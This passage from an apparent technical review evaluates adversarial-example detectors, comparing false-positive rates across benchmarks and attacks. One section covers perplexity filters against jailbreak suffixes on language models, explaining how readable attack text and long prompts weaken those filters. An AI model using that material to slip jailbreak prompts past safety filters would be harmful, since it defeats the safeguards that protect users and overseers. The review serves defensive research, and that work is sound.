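On average, data from a different attack were better than no attack data, though the richer features may explain some of the difference. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, the CW figures would correspond to false positive rates of roughly 16%, 39% and 75% at 95% detection.

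The results behind these averages varied a lot. The FGSM-trained detector did better than the clean-only one in 12 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and attack, but it did worse on all three attacks for the ResNet classifier on SVHN.

The Mahalanobis detector had its worst result with that classifier. When trained on FGSM, it had an AUROC of 0.996 against FGSM but only 0.722 against DeepFool. DeepFool is harder to detect, but a Mahalanobis detector trained on it reached 0.957, so most of the drop came from training on the wrong attack. At 95% detection, an AUROC of 0.957 corresponds to an FPR of roughly 21%, and 0.722 to roughly 79%. The clean-only autoencoder detector had an AUROC of 0.894 against DeepFool and would have been a better choice than the Mahalanobis detector trained on FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with the DenseNet classifier, by contrast, the Mahalanobis detector did equally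 well against DeepFool whether it was trained on DeepFool or FGSM.

Wójcik and colleagues offer a plausible reason why training on FGSM can mislead a detector. FGSM examples look abnormal in a network's early layers, while DeepFool, CW and PGD examples stand out mainly in the last layers. A classifier trained on FGSM may therefore give the early layers too much weight, much as the detector in the two-attack example relied on the wrong feature.

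None of these results includes an FPR, but *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) reports one. Its detector is designed for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to the activations it receives. An attacked image starts near other images of its true class and has to end up among images of another class, so some of its corrections should be unusual. The detector records each correction's size and its angle to a fixed direction. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then uses these measurements to separate clean from attacked images.

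Karkar and colleagues trained this detector, along with Mahalanobis and NSS, on FGSM with a limit of 0.03 and tested them on seven other attacks. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The detection rates include only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Boundary is a black-box attack that starts with a large change to the image and gradually shrinks it.

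| Unknown attack | Transport detector: detection rate (FPR) | Mahalanobis: detection rate (FPR) | NSS: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 97% (6.7%) | 80% (21%) | 93% |
| BIM | 99% (6.0%) | 79% (21%) | 94% |
| AutoAttack | 99% (8.1%) | 81% (23%) | 10% |
| DeepFool | 93% (6.3%) | 80% (18%) | 8% |
| CW | 92% (5.6%) | 79% (19%) | 9% |
| HopSkipJump | 93% (6.7%) | 78% (19%) | 10% |
| Boundary | 93% (6.7%) | 79% (19%) | 26% |

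NSS behaved almost exactly like the detector trained on attack A. It caught well over 90% of the examples from APGD and BIM, which are closely related to FGSM. Its detection rate for DeepFool, CW, AutoAttack and HopSkipJump was only a few percentage points above its FPR in the FGSM test, which was 5.4%.

Supervised detectors can work on unknown attacks, and the transport detector is a strong example. On CIFAR-10 it had both a higher detection rate and a lower FPR than Mahalanobis for every attack, so the unequal thresholds don't affect the ranking. Its results on CIFAR-100 were weaker: it caught 73% to 75% of examples from AutoAttack, DeepFool, CW and HopSkipJump, at FPRs between 3.7% and 7.8%. Mahalanobis caught almost as many, at an FPR of about 8%. Reaching 95% detection on CIFAR-100 would take a much lower threshold, and Karkar and colleagues don't report what FPR that would give.

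The FPRs in this experiment are also less exact than they look. All seven tests used detectors trained on FGSM, and a fixed detector has the same FPR on a fixed set of clean images whichever attack is tested. Yet the transport detector's FPR on CIFAR-100 varies from 3.7% to 9.0%, so the detectors or the clean images must have differed between tests.

Karkar and colleagues found that a change that improves detection of known attacks can worsen detection of unknown ones. They retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier so that its blocks moved clean images as little as possible. For a transport detector trained on FGSM, this raised accuracy on FGSM from 97.1% to 98.7% but lowered accuracy on CW from 93% to 75%. They suggest that the retraining makes the features of the training attack less varied, so the detector fits that attack too narrowly. Wójcik and colleagues also suspect a trade-off between near-perfect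 results on the training attack and good results on others.

### Good transfer results from 2025 and 2026

FeatureLens, which uses only features of the image itself, did far better than NSS on unknown attacks. Yang and colleagues tested it in 16 combinations of training and test data, and the version with XGBoost averaged 95.22% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.994. If the test sets were balanced, its average FPR was at most 9.6%. However, four attacks give only 12 pairs of different attacks. The other four combinations apparently involve a mixed set of all four attacks, including the one used in training.

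Ben Hmida and colleagues report even lower FPRs for NeuroTrace. Like the method of Goibert and colleagues, it turns each run of the classifier into a graph. Each node is an active channel or neuron, described by the average, size and sparsity of its activations, and the edges carry the network's weights. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, then classifies the graph as clean or attacked.

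To test the detector on unknown attacks, Ben Hmida and colleagues trained it on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box ones, then did the reverse. The FPR at 95% detection was 0% in five of the six tests. It was 3.3% in the sixth, where the detector was trained on white-box attacks and tested on SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

Those tests were probably very small, since nearly all of the percentages are what 30 clean and 30 attacked images would give, with each image worth 3.3 points. Zero false alarms among 30 clean images is compatible with a true FPR of up to 9.5% (at 95% confidence). The attacks were also unusually strong, with an L-infinity limit of up to 0.3, nearly ten times the common 8/255. Large changes of any kind may have similar effects inside the network, which would make a new attack easier to recognise.

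Ben Hmida and colleagues also compared NeuroTrace with CIGA, a graph method that trains a one-class classifier on clean inputs. NeuroTrace had the higher detection rate for all six attacks, for example 99.75% for PGD, compared with CIGA's 90.09%. They report no FPR for either detector in this comparison, so it does not show that attack data lowered the FPR. NeuroTrace's figures for FGSM and PGD also match its accuracy in a test where its training data included every attack.

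*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compares supervised and unsupervised detectors at equal FPRs in a neighbouring field, network intrusion detection. The malicious traffic is not altered to fool a model, so the results are only indirect evidence about adversarial examples. The supervised detectors were trained on all but one family of attacks, then tested on the missing family at an FPR of 1%. XGBoost caught 10% of port scans and 4% of brute-force attacks. A random forest did best but still missed about half. Unsupervised detectors at the same FPR did worse on average.

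In the same experiments, the researchers trained each model five times with different random starting points, and detection of unknown attacks sometimes varied widely between runs. One neural network caught 88.2% of unknown botnet traffic in one run and none of it in the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. This can happen because several rules can fit the training data equally well but rank inputs unlike that data differently. Testing on an unknown attack after a single training run could therefore easily give the wrong impression.

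*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a suitable test design for attacked images, using models that take both images and text. It sets the threshold on clean development images, with a target FPR of 2%, then selects features using one attack and tests them on a different one.

### When the protected network changes

Many detectors use the activations of the network they protect, so replacing that network can be as disruptive as a new attack. In the lemma's terms, both densities change at once. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested this in *GraphRectify* with three replacements: ResNet18 with ResNet34, ResNet34 with ResNet18, and ResNet18 with MobileNetV2. When they reused the old detector unchanged, the average AUROC was 0.299. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than attacked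 ones.

When the network is replaced, GraphRectify keeps most of the old detector. The detector summarises four stages of the network as four lists of numbers and analyses how they relate to each other. The part that analyses these relationships stays fixed. GraphRectify trains only the step that produces the four lists from the new network, together with a small correction that also uses the old network's lists for the same image. Both networks therefore have to process every input.

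The average AUROC rose to 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. Training from scratch was better with 1% of the new network's training data (0.789 against 0.764), but GraphRectify was better with 5% or more. Both approaches require generating attacks on the new network.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used only detector-aware attacks, so their AUROCs are lower than they would be against an attacker who ignores the detector. They report no FPRs. If the detector's scores for clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.877 would mean flagging about half of all clean images to catch 95% of attacks, and 0.840 would mean flagging about 59%.

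### Perplexity filters for language models

Some attacks on language models add a string of odd-looking text to a prompt, so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. A natural unsupervised defence is to flag text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity, which *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines for a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) as

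PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

Here Pr is the probability that the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A threshold on perplexity is a density detector with a correction for length, and it shares the typical weakness of density detectors. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity and so cause many false positives. The perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but did poorly against one that produces readable text.

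In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of many kinds of ordinary prompts with GPT-2, an older language model. They also concluded that false positives were a serious obstacle for a plain threshold. They then trained a classifier on clean and attacked prompts with two features, perplexity and the number of tokens. The classifier largely solved the false-positive problem and still caught most of the attacks in their test.

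Prompt length helps a classifier because the same attack string raises perplexity less in a long prompt than in a short one. Suppose a prompt has 30 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, followed by an attack string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/5,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 182. With 280 ordinary tokens instead of 30, the perplexity is only about 29. A single threshold low enough to catch the long prompt would also flag a lot of clean text, including short prompts with one or two rare words. A classifier that also uses length can apply a high perplexity threshold to short prompts and a lower one to long prompts.

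A developer could also account for prompt length without attack data by using a better perplexity feature. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a filter that computes perplexity over short windows, so that ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt cannot average out the attack string's high perplexity. The paper still calls perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed". Because the trained classifier relies on perplexity, data from unreadable attacks cannot teach it to catch readable ones.

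### More attacks in the training data

One way to handle unknown attacks is to train on many different attacks, so that the detector estimates the ratio for their mixture. In the two-attack example, training on A and B together gives a rule close to "flag if either feature is high". At a 5% FPR, that rule catches about 86% of each attack, and detecting 95% of either raises the FPR to about 16%. This is a little worse than a specialised detector for A, but much better than the distance detector's 28%.

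Each additional known attack makes the rule less selective. Suppose there are 100 features and 100 known attacks, each of which adds 3 to a different feature. At a 5% FPR, the corresponding rule would catch about 42% of each attack, still far more than the distance detector's 16%, but a detector that only had to catch one attack would catch 91%. The effect may be small in practice. When Ben Hmida and colleagues trained a single NeuroTrace detector on six attacks together, the FPR at 95% detection was 0% for each attack, while separate detectors had FPRs of up to 2.5%.

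Variety helps only if the new attack resembles something in the mixture. If an attack subtracted 3 from the first feature, the rule trained on A and B would flag only 2.5% of the attacked inputs, half the rate at which it flags clean inputs. The distance detector would still catch 77%. The choice of training attack can also matter. Karkar and colleagues trained detectors for a CIFAR-100 classifier on one attack at a time, then tested how well they detected SVHN digits, which are out-of-distribution images. The FPR at 95% detection was 8.9% after training on CW and 32.7% after training on AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

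Another reply is to retrain the detector whenever a new attack appears. Vashagh and Razavi-Far mention MetaAdvDet, a 2019 method that trains a detector to adapt to new attacks. Retraining turns an unknown attack into a known one, so the lemma applies again. But it comes too late for the inputs that have already got through, and somebody first has to find examples of the attack among inputs the detector didn't flag. If 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector misses them all, an operator checking unflagged inputs at random would have to look at about 100,000 to find 100 examples.

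An unsupervised detector running alongside could shorten that search. At a detection rate of 77% and an FPR of 5%, about 1.5% of its alarms would be real attacks, so the operator would find 100 examples in roughly 6,600 alarms. The examples would be biased towards attacks that this detector can detect, but they would be enough to start retraining.

An operator can run both detectors without raising the overall FPR. In the two-attack example, the operator could set the detector trained on A and the distance detector to an FPR of 2.5% each and flag any input that either one flags. Together they would flag less than 5% of clean inputs and catch about 86% of A and 68% of B. Compared with using the detector trained on A alone, detection would fall by 5 percentage points on the known attack and rise by 63 on the unknown one.

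## Detectors compared at unequal false-positive rates

Most studies of detectors use their own attacks, networks and clean images, so the detectors are hard to compare. In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran three supervised and five unsupervised detectors through the same tests, but did not hold the false-positive rate equal. On average, the detectors flagged between 0% and 22% of clean images, depending on the detector and the dataset.

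### How the benchmark worked

The supervised detectors were KD+BU, LID and NSS. The unsupervised ones were feature squeezing, MagNet, NIC and two that add extra classifiers to the late layers of the target network:

- Deep neural rejection (DNR) trains three support vector machines on different layers and a fourth on their outputs. It flags an image if the fourth gives no class a high enough probability.
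- SFAD, which Aldahdooh and colleagues designed themselves, combines three warning signs: high uncertainty in its extra classifiers, low confidence, and a label that differs from the target network's.

Each dataset had 17 to 19 white-box settings, each combining an attack with a perturbation size. The four black-box attacks were Square, HopSkipJump, spatial transformation and a pixel attack that uses evolutionary search to find a few pixels to change. For the transferred attacks, the researchers trained one substitute network for each target network. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. The detection rates cover only images that fooled the target network.

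KD+BU and LID had the most help from attack data. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a separate version of each detector for every white-box and black-box setting, using the 70/30 split described earlier. The white-box results for LID on CIFAR-10 therefore come from 18 different detectors. An operator would have to choose among them without knowing which attack to expect.

NSS had one version per dataset, trained only on PGD examples. Its training data came from the whole test set, so it had apparently already trained on the clean images used to test it. Its FPR on new images could be higher.

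The researchers set target FPRs in advance for the unsupervised detectors, using 5% for feature squeezing, 10% for DNR and SFAD, and 5% for MagNet (1% on MNIST). For NIC's final one-class SVM, they let at most 10% of training images fall outside the boundary.

The table gives the average results for the white-box attacks, with the detection rate first and the FPR second.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
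|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU (supervised) | 53.0% / 2.3% | 46.3% / 3.9% | 48.7% / 8.6% | 30.6% / 1.9% |
| LID (supervised) | 76.1% / 1.2% | 67.1% / 10.0% | 58.5% / 10.8% | 45.9% / 8.1% |
| NSS (supervised) | 77.2% / 0.0% | 47.9% / 6.6% | 54.2% / 0.5% | 44.8% / 21.9% |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6% / 5.3% | 43.9% / 5.1% | 35.1% / 5.1% | 28.6% / 5.3% |
| MagNet | 78.7% / 0.2% | 10.1% / 0.8% | 40.4% / 0.5% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
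| DNR | 67.2% / 10.0% | 27.2% / 10.0% | 34.5% / 10.0% | Not tested |
| SFAD | 90.0% / 10.8% | 51.7% / 10.9% | 49.8% / 11.0% | 35.5% / 16.4% |
| NIC | 99.8% / 10.1% | 78.7% / 10.1% | 85.7% / 10.0% | 100% / 10.1% |

### How thresholds affect the ranking

NIC has the highest detection rate on CIFAR-10 and MagNet the lowest. But NIC flagged 13 times as many clean images as MagNet, and changing a detector's threshold can change its detection rate a lot. For example, the verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far detects 39% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 22% at 1%.

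MagNet's target FPR on CIFAR-10 was 5%, but its measured FPR was 0.8%. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because a threshold set on 5,000 clean images would normally put the FPR within about 0.6 percentage points of the target. Aldahdooh and colleagues don't explain the gap, and they count the low FPR as an advantage of MagNet. Lowering the threshold until MagNet flagged 5% of the clean test images would have made the comparison fairer.

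A lower threshold might not have helped much, though. In 14 of the 18 white-box settings on CIFAR-10, MagNet flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of clean ones. A strict threshold can explain a low detection rate, but not one below the FPR. Nearly all of MagNet's 10% average detection rate comes from three settings: the strongest version of FGSM (100%), DeepFool (57%) and one version of CW (13%).

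LID's FPR averages 10.0% but varies widely between settings. The table shows five of its results for PGD on CIFAR-10.

| PGD setting | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| L1 limit of 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L1 limit of 10 | 48.2% | 24.7% |
| L2 limit of 0.5 | 78.0% | 17.7% |
| L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 94.4% | 1.8% |
| L-infinity limit of 16/255 | 99.2% | 0.3% |

Aldahdooh and colleagues list no target FPR for the supervised detectors, so they probably kept the default threshold of 0.5. That threshold could explain the first row. They counted images with random noise as clean when training KD+BU and LID. If there was one noisy image for each clean one, attacked images made up a third of the training data. When the features are uninformative, logistic regression gives every image a score close to that share, about 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

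Any detector has a detection rate and an FPR of zero if its threshold is high enough, so that result doesn't measure how well its features separate adversarial examples from other inputs. On Tiny-ImageNet, both rates were zero in 7 of the 17 white-box settings for KD+BU and in 5 for LID. These zeros lower each detector's average detection rate and average FPR.

The false-positive rates for KD+BU and LID may also include false alarms on noisy images, while the thresholds for the unsupervised detectors are set on clean images.

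The default threshold probably also explains why the FPR for NSS ranged from 0.0% on MNIST to about 22% on Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, NSS detected about 20% of PGD examples with an L1 limit of 15, slightly fewer than flagging images at random would catch at the same FPR.

### Detectors with similar false-positive rates

Comparing detectors with similar FPRs is fairer. On CIFAR-10, LID and NIC both had an average FPR of about 10%. At that rate, NIC detected 79% of the white-box attacks and LID detected 67%, even though LID was trained on each attack and NIC on none.

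Results in the individual settings are more mixed. A detector with both a higher detection rate and a lower FPR is clearly better at its chosen threshold. By this standard, NIC was better in seven of the 18 settings, mostly versions of PGD limited by the L1 or L2 norm. LID was better in four: JSMA and the three versions of FGSM. In the other seven, the detector that caught more attacks also flagged more clean images, so the results don't show which was better.

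NIC's lead also disappears on the black-box attacks. The table compares the four detectors whose FPR on CIFAR-10 averaged roughly 10% in the white-box tests. It lists only the detection rate for transferred attacks because Aldahdooh and colleagues reused the white-box FPRs.

| Detector | White-box: detection / FPR | Black-box: detection / FPR | Transferred: detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID (supervised) | 67.1% / 10.0% | 88.8% / 7.1% | 30.4% |
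| NIC | 78.7% / 10.1% | 58.2% / 10.1% | Not tested |
| SFAD | 51.7% / 10.9% | 93.0% / 10.9% | 65.5% |
| DNR | 27.2% / 10.0% | 45.5% / 10.0% | 29.3% |

LID, again trained on each attack, caught far more black-box attacks than NIC at a lower average FPR. SFAD caught slightly more than LID but had a higher FPR. The unsupervised detectors also differed more from each other than from LID. In the white-box tests, the detection rates of NIC and DNR differed by 52 percentage points at the same FPR, while those of NIC and LID differed by only 12.

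NSS and feature squeezing make another useful pair. On CIFAR-10, NSS caught 48% of white-box attacks at an FPR of 6.6%, and feature squeezing caught 44% at 5.1%. Allowing for the FPRs, they look about equally good. But each had the higher detection rate in nine of the 18 settings, often by a wide margin:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | NSS | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity limit of 16/255 | 99.9% | 35.3% |
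| PGD, L-infinity limit of 16/255 | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| PGD, L2 limit of 0.25 | 7.4% | 73.6% |
| PGD, L1 limit of 5 | 5.3% | 75.6% |

NSS misses changes too faint to leave traces in the pixels. Feature squeezing can miss strong attacks, which may push an image so far into the wrong class that simplifying it barely changes the model's prediction. Their similar averages therefore depend on how many strong and faint attacks the benchmark included.

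NSS and MagNet also had similar FPRs on two of the datasets. On MNIST, NSS caught an average of 77% of white-box attacks at an FPR of 0.0%, and MagNet caught 79% at 0.2%. On SVHN, both had an FPR of about 0.5%, but NSS caught 54% of white-box attacks and MagNet 40%. For black-box attacks on SVHN, NSS caught 68% and MagNet 24%, although NSS had trained only on PGD. The SVHN results are the benchmark's best evidence in favor of a supervised detector at an equal FPR, though NSS may have seen the clean test images in training.

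The unsupervised NIC did better on average than the supervised LID on white-box attacks, but the supervised NSS did better than the unsupervised MagNet on SVHN, so these pairs don't show that either kind of detector is better overall. Detectors with similar averages in these pairs can still perform very differently on particular attacks.

### When the same attack comes from another network

The transferred attacks are a harder test for KD+BU and LID, because both detectors were trained on examples from attacks on the target network itself. For CIFAR-10, the substitute network differed from the target only in having an extra dropout layer and being trained separately. The table shows the detection rates for PGD in the L-infinity norm.

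| Detector | White-box, 8/255 | Transferred, 8/255 | White-box, 16/255 | Transferred, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 92.3% | 1.9% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| LID | 94.4% | 2.8% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| NSS | 57.1% | 51.4% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Feature squeezing | 8.2% | 46.4% | 0.2% | 15.0% |
| MagNet | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| DNR | 11.3% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 8.6% |
| SFAD | 29.5% | 26.5% | 52.9% | 8.9% |

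At a perturbation size of 8/255, KD+BU and LID flagged transferred examples barely more often than clean images, on which their FPRs were 1.0% and 1.8%. Examples generated on a different network can in effect be an unseen attack, even if the attack's name and perturbation size match those used in training.

KD+BU may have failed on transferred examples because it learned to treat low uncertainty as a sign of attack. Feinman and colleagues found that uncertainty falls when an attack continues well past the change of label, as PGD on the target network does. Transferred examples probably don't go as far into the target's wrong class, so their uncertainty would be higher and the detector would give them a lower score.

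NSS examines only the image, so the network that produced the attack matters less. Feature squeezing improved, probably because simplifying the image can more easily undo an attack that barely fools the target.

The large drops were mainly on BIM and PGD. On CIFAR-10, detection of DeepFool examples rose from 54% in the white-box test to 84% under transfer for KD+BU, and from 64% to 88% for LID. On average, LID caught more white-box attacks than SFAD at a similar FPR, but SFAD caught more than twice as many transferred attacks as LID.

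### NIC's perfect score on Tiny-ImageNet

On Tiny-ImageNet, NIC detected 100% of the adversarial examples in all 21 white-box and black-box settings, including very faint changes and rotated and shifted images. No other detector came close. On CIFAR-10, however, NIC detected only 44% of FGSM examples with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Aldahdooh and colleagues got these results without tuning NIC's classifiers, because tuning would have taken too much computation.

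NIC's FPR was between 9.99% and 10.12% on all four datasets, almost exactly the 10% limit in its settings. If the true rate were exactly 10%, chance alone would typically move the rate measured on about 10,000 new images by 0.3 percentage points. Four results this close to the limit suggest that the researchers measured the FPR on the clean images they had used to fit the detector, which is another reason for caution.

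If so, NIC could get a perfect score by flagging everything it had not seen before. Its FPR on the training images would stay at 10% and it would catch every attack, but it would flag nearly every new clean image. Some of NIC's settings make this possible. Its layer classifiers appear to measure the similarity of two images as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between up to 5,000 features of each. A squared distance of 10 gives a similarity of only 0.00005, so any new image, clean or adversarial, could look unlike all the training images.

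NIC could also get a perfect score if the researchers prepared or stored clean and attacked images differently. Running NIC on new clean images, prepared the same way as the attacked ones, would test both explanations. Until someone does this, the 100% score is weak evidence that NIC works on Tiny-ImageNet.

The comparison between NIC and LID is uncertain too, since NIC's true FPR on CIFAR-10 could also be above 10%. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues' summary, the original NIC paper reports an FPR of 14.6% on ImageNet with one classifier. The same paper reports an FPR of around 14.5% for LID on ImageNet, with an average detection rate of 82%.

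### Two conclusions from the same results

Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that supervised detectors generally perform better, but only on known attacks. They also conclude that neither kind has an advantage in false positives, which depend on the particular detector. Because nobody can list every future attack, they recommend more work on unsupervised detectors.

The first conclusion fits the theory, since training on examples of an attack should help a detector catch that attack, but the benchmark only partly supports it. On CIFAR-10, the three supervised detectors averaged 54% detection on white-box attacks and the five unsupervised ones averaged 42%. That gap depends partly on MagNet's accidental strictness and on the researchers' choice of detectors. NIC had the highest average on every dataset, though its FPR is in doubt.

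The second conclusion is harder to interpret because the FPRs of most unsupervised detectors largely reflect the targets researchers set and therefore show little about the detectors themselves. With a target of 1% instead of 10%, SFAD would have looked much better on false positives and worse on detection. To learn whether supervised or unsupervised detectors flag fewer clean images, one has to compare them at the same detection rate.

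The benchmark allows this only in a few cases. Among the 144 combinations of detector and white-box setting on CIFAR-10, the detection rate reached 95% in just 13. In those cases, the reported FPR is an upper limit on the FPR at 95% detection:

| Detector | Settings with at least 95% detection | Highest FPR in those settings |
|---|---|---|
| KD+BU (supervised) | 2 | 0.07% |
| LID (supervised) | 2 | 0.4% |
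| NSS (supervised) | 2 | 6.6% |
| MagNet | 1 | 0.8% |
| SFAD | 1 | 10.9% |
| NIC | 5 | 10.1% |

The two settings for KD+BU and LID were the stronger versions of BIM and PGD. On these known attacks, both supervised detectors could detect nearly all adversarial examples with very few false positives. NIC detected every example in the same two settings, but its FPR at 95% detection could be up to about 10%, so the results don't show whether it was worse than the supervised detectors.

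In the other 131 combinations, an operator would have to lower the threshold to catch 95% of attacks. This could raise the FPR far above the one reported in the benchmark, but the benchmark doesn't provide enough information to calculate the new rate.

### A detector with the highest average

*Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reused the benchmark's results in a later comparison. The paper describes AEAE, an unsupervised detector that uses both of MagNet's measurements: the reconstruction error and the change in the classifier's output. An isolation forest trained on these two numbers for 400 clean images flags unusual combinations.

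The two measurements detect different attacks. In a case study on CIFAR-10, PGD examples had unusually large reconstruction errors, but the classifier's output changed about as little as it did for clean images. CW examples showed the reverse.

Liu and colleagues compared AEAE with six other detectors over nine attack settings on CIFAR-10. AEAE detected every FGSM, BIM and PGD example and between 81% and 86% of DeepFool and CW examples. It had the highest average detection rate of the seven, at a false-positive rate of 10%, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is relatively high.

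The results for the other six detectors exactly match those of Aldahdooh and colleagues, but AEAE protected a different network and was tested on only 100 clean images. Ten false alarms in 100 images give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 18% for the true FPR. AEAE's FPR of 10.0% is not meaningfully lower than NIC's 10.08%, although Liu and colleagues call AEAE superior on both measures.

The nine settings also leave out JSMA and PGD in the L1 and L2 norms. The table shows how much these omissions change the averages. The averages in its right-hand column are recalculated from the individual results, because the printed averages for LID and AEAE don't match those results.

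| Detector | All 18 settings: detection / FPR | The nine settings: detection / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| KD+BU (supervised) | 46.3% / 3.9% | 62.8% / 3.0% |
| LID (supervised) | 67.1% / 10.0% | 76.5% / 5.8% |
| NSS (supervised) | 47.9% / 6.6% | 70.4% / 6.6% |
| Feature squeezing | 43.9% / 5.1% | 26.0% / 5.1% |
| MagNet | 10.1% / 0.8% | 7.2% / 0.8% |
| NIC | 78.7% / 10.1% | 81.5% / 10.1% |
| AEAE | Not tested | 94.6% / 10.0% |

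NSS and feature squeezing were only 4 percentage points apart over all 18 settings, but over these nine the gap is 44 points.

On ImageNet, AEAE had many more false alarms. Liu and colleagues report precision there instead of the FPR, but the number of false alarms can be calculated. AEAE flagged about 14 of the 50 clean images in most of the FGSM and PGD tests, an FPR of 28%, and about 23 in the CW tests, or 46%.

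### Recent tests with one target rate

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2021 comparison with every detector set to the same FPR. Ben Hmida and Khan report the FPR at 95% detection for their own detector, but leave to future work a broader comparison with detectors that don't use graphs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compare five detectors at an FPR of 5%, but they run a separate detector-aware attack against each one.

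*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* comes closest to comparing supervised and unsupervised detectors at the same false-positive rate. It sets every method to a target rate of 2% on clean images, but all the methods in its main comparison use attack examples, so none is unsupervised. The researchers also tried reconstruction error, which needs no attack data, but dropped it because it was almost the same for clean and attacked images.

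Even with a shared target, the actual FPRs were very different when the images changed. In one test, the researchers built the detectors with medical images and then ran them on everyday photographs, using 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The precision and detection rates imply these results for an attack called M-Attack:

| Method | Detection rate | Actual FPR (target 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on attention patterns | 34% | 2% |
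| Sparse features from three layers | 99% | 10% |
| Average activations from one layer | 100% | 100% |

The method with the highest detection rate flagged every clean image. For a fair comparison, researchers therefore need to measure the false-positive rate on the test images as well as set one target rate.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. It sets thresholds for false-positive rates (FPRs) of 1% and 5%, then reports the actual FPR on separate harmless prompts. It runs this test once on a curated collection of prompts and once on prompts from real users. The curated version sets its thresholds with only 200 prompts, so the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the two or three highest scores.

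## Testing a detector on several attacks at once

The 2021 benchmark measures a separate detection rate for each attack, but an attacker needs only one attack that evades the detector. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a stricter test. It alters each clean image in several ways and counts the image as detected only if the detector flags every altered version that fools the classifier.

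### The worst-case rule

The test takes one group of attacks at a time, usually attacks with the same norm and perturbation size. For each clean image, it has four steps:

1. Run every attack in the group on the image.
2. Discard the versions that the classifier still labels correctly.
3. Score each remaining version with the detector.
4. Count a success if the detector flags all of them, and a miss if even one gets through.

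Each attack starts from the clean image, and the changes are never added together, although the paper calls the attacks simultaneous. The detector scores each clean image once, so the FPR is still the fraction of clean images flagged as adversarial.

Suppose a detector catches each of four attacks 95% of the time and its misses are independent. It then catches all four 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. To catch all four 95% of the time, it must catch each one about 98.7% of the time, which requires a lower threshold and produces more false positives. For the hypothetical detector A described earlier, the FPR at 95% detection of all attacks together would rise from 36% for one attack to 59% for four and 74% for twelve.

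In practice, misses are probably not independent, because all four attacked versions come from the same photograph. If the detector misses each attack on 5% of photographs, the joint rate can range from 80%, when no two misses fall on the same photograph, to 95%, when it misses all four attacks on the same photographs.

The rule also lowers the AUROC of random scores from the usual 0.5 to 1/(m + 1), or 0.2 for four attacks, because all m attacked versions must now score higher than the clean image. Granese and colleagues describe KD+BU as worse than random in most settings, but that is too harsh where its AUROC is below 0.5 only because many attacks had to be detected together.

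### Four objectives for the attacker

FGSM, BIM and PGD all need an objective, a number that the attacker tries to increase. Granese and colleagues use four:

- Cross-entropy, the standard choice, rises as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence rises as the class probabilities move away from those for the clean image.
- Fisher-Rao distance has the same aim but measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities differently.
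- The Gini score rises as the classifier becomes less sure of any label.

The Gini score is the odd one out. For class probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, it is

1 − √(q₁² + q₂² + …).

If the classifier is 99% sure that a cat is a truck, the cross-entropy is high but the Gini score is only about 0.01. With ten classes at 10% each, the Gini score is 0.68. Attacks that maximise the Gini score therefore produce examples near the boundaries between classes instead of deep inside a wrong class.

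In a small experiment, Granese and colleagues drew 300 points from each of two overlapping clouds, trained a simple classifier to separate them, and attacked it with PGD. They then trained one detector on cross-entropy attacks and another on Gini attacks.

| Detector trained on | Accuracy on cross-entropy attacks | Accuracy on Gini attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy attacks | 71% | 62% |
| Gini attacks | 63% | 87% |
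| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

Each detector did much worse on the objective it was not trained on, and training on both was a reasonable compromise. But the attacks differed in more than their objective, because the researchers used a perturbation limit of 1.2 for cross-entropy and 5 for Gini to make both cut the classifier's accuracy to 50%. The researchers also had only 180 clean points for training and testing the detectors, so the drop from 71% to 62% could also be partly chance.

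### Five detectors under the rule

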